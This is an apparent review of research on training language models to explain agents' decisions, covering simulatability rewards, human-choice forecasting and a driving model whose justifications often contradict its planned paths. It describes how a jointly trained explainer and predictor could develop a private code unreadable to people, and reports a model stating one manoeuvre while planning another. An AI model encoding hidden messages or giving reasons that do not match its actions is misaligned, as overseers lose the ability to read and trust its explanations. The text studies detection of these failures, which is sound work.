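Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained language models to explain the decisions of other agents, including units in the video game StarCraft and language models answering multiple-choice questions. The explainer receives the situation but not the decision, so it can't just restate what the agent did. A second language model receives the situation and the explanation, and the explainer's reward depends on the probability this second model assigns to the agent's actual decision. Each sentence also earns the explainer a reward equal to the change in that probability when the sentence is added. These changes add up to the probability with the whole explanation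 minus the probability without it, which is a simulatability gain.

Because one language model's judgments are noisy, Yang and colleagues trained another model to estimate the rewards. Using the raw rewards instead lowered performance by 6.9% to 12.4%. The full method beat other training methods by 1.9% to 18.2%, and human evaluators rated its explanations highest for accuracy and logic.

Hiding the decision stops the explainer from copying it, but the explainer can still work out what the agent will probably do and state that, and the second model will give the same answer. On a mathematics question, for example, the explainer can solve the problem itself and give the correct answer, which most competent models would also choose. A high reward therefore shows that the explainer can predict the agent's decision, but the reasons it gives may not be the agent's. To encourage true reasons, developers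 could base the reward on predictions for an edited situation that the explainer hasn't seen, instead of the one it has just read.

Forecasting people's choices raises a similar difficulty. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write out its reasoning about a choice between gambles and then forecast the share of people who would choose each option. One such choice was between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The main reward was 1 minus the gap between the forecast and the actual share.

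On 1,462 new problems, the trained model had a mean squared error of 0.0148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Two versions trained to forecast without reasoning scored 0.0144 and 0.0155, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The model evidently didn't need the written reasons to forecast well, so its accuracy can't show that those reasons are right. The model also forecasts the choices of a group, not one person. If 71% of people choose the gamble, they may do so for different reasons, in which case a single fluent explanation wouldn't be true of everyone who chose it.

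A control in the same study is more encouraging. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on the choices of an artificial agent that always picks the option with the higher average payout, the model's reasoning changed to match. It had referred more to psychological factors and biases when trained on human choices. The reasoning therefore depends on whose choices the model is explaining, as it should, even if it doesn't fully account for them.

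### Better driving, mismatched reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* compared several rewards for a driving model that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and then plans a path for the next six seconds. The study shows how different rewards affect written reasons, though it doesn't test an outside explainer, because the model explains its own driving. The table gives results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Another model, Gemini, judged whether each justification matched the planned path.

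| Training reward | Path error (lower is better) | Justifications consistent with the path |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 6.12 | 43.2% |
| An accurate path | 4.17 | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that makes the model's own path more probable | 5.55 | 38.0% |
| Reasoning and driving that match the expert's, according to a model judge | 4.28 | 64.8% |
| An accurate path and approval from a trained critic | 4.32 | 71.1% |

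Training for an accurate path cut the path error by about a third and made the justifications more consistent, but 41% of them still didn't match the path. In one scene with a cyclist, the model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

The reward most relevant to explainers measures how much the model's own reasoning raises the probability it gives its path. This is a simulatability gain in which the explainer is also the predictor. Training on this reward made the justifications less consistent. Evidently, text can raise the probability a model gives its path without describing that path correctly.

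The critic did best, but part of its lead may come from learning Gemini's tendencies, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training examples and graded the results. Gemini agreed reasonably well with four human annotators, matching their majority on 83 of the 94 justification-and-path pairs that had one.

The researchers also edited hazards into 66 scenes. With the critic, the model's reasoning and path both responded properly in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) after training for accurate paths alone. These counts are far too small to establish a difference.

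### Explanations that become codes

If developers train an explainer and a predictor together, the two may develop a private code. "The robot proceeded calmly" could come to mean the long corridor and "the robot proceeded steadily" the short one. The predictor would be right every time, even though a person reading the explanations would learn nothing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards any wording that improves the predictions.

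The training method in *Translate Policy to Language* has some features that could let such a code develop. It alternates between training the explainer and training the reward model, which takes the explainer's internal representation of the text as input. But people predicted the agents' decisions more accurately with these explanations than with those from the other methods, which is good evidence that the explanations weren't merely a code.

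The most direct safeguard is to test the explanations on a predictor that had no part in the training. If accuracy is 95% with the training predictor but 72% with a new one, and was 70% with no explanation, most of the apparent gain depended on using the training predictor. The final test should include predictors from other developers and, if the explanations are meant for people, some human predictors. A tester can also have another model paraphrase each explanation. "It avoids ramps" and "it steers clear of slopes" should lead to the same forecasts. A code that depends on the word "calmly" would probably be lost in the rewording. The tester can also change "ramp" to "crowd" in the explanation and check whether the forecasts change to match. If they don't, the predictor is responding to something other than the stated reason.

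New predictors won't help if the explanation only lists the answers in plain English. There are only four combinations of ramp and crowd, so an explainer that has seen all four could state the route for each without giving any reason. The final test therefore needs situations not seen in training, such as a ramp in the long corridor or a third route through the loading bay.

None of this exposes a false reason that predicts well everywhere the tester looks. To catch one, the tester needs agents whose reasons are known and has to keep them out of the explainer's training data. Testers should hold back whole kinds of rule as well as individual robots, because an explainer trained on 50 robots that each avoid something could learn to look for whatever the robot avoids. It could then do well on a fifty-first robot of the same kind without being any better at explaining one that follows a timetable.
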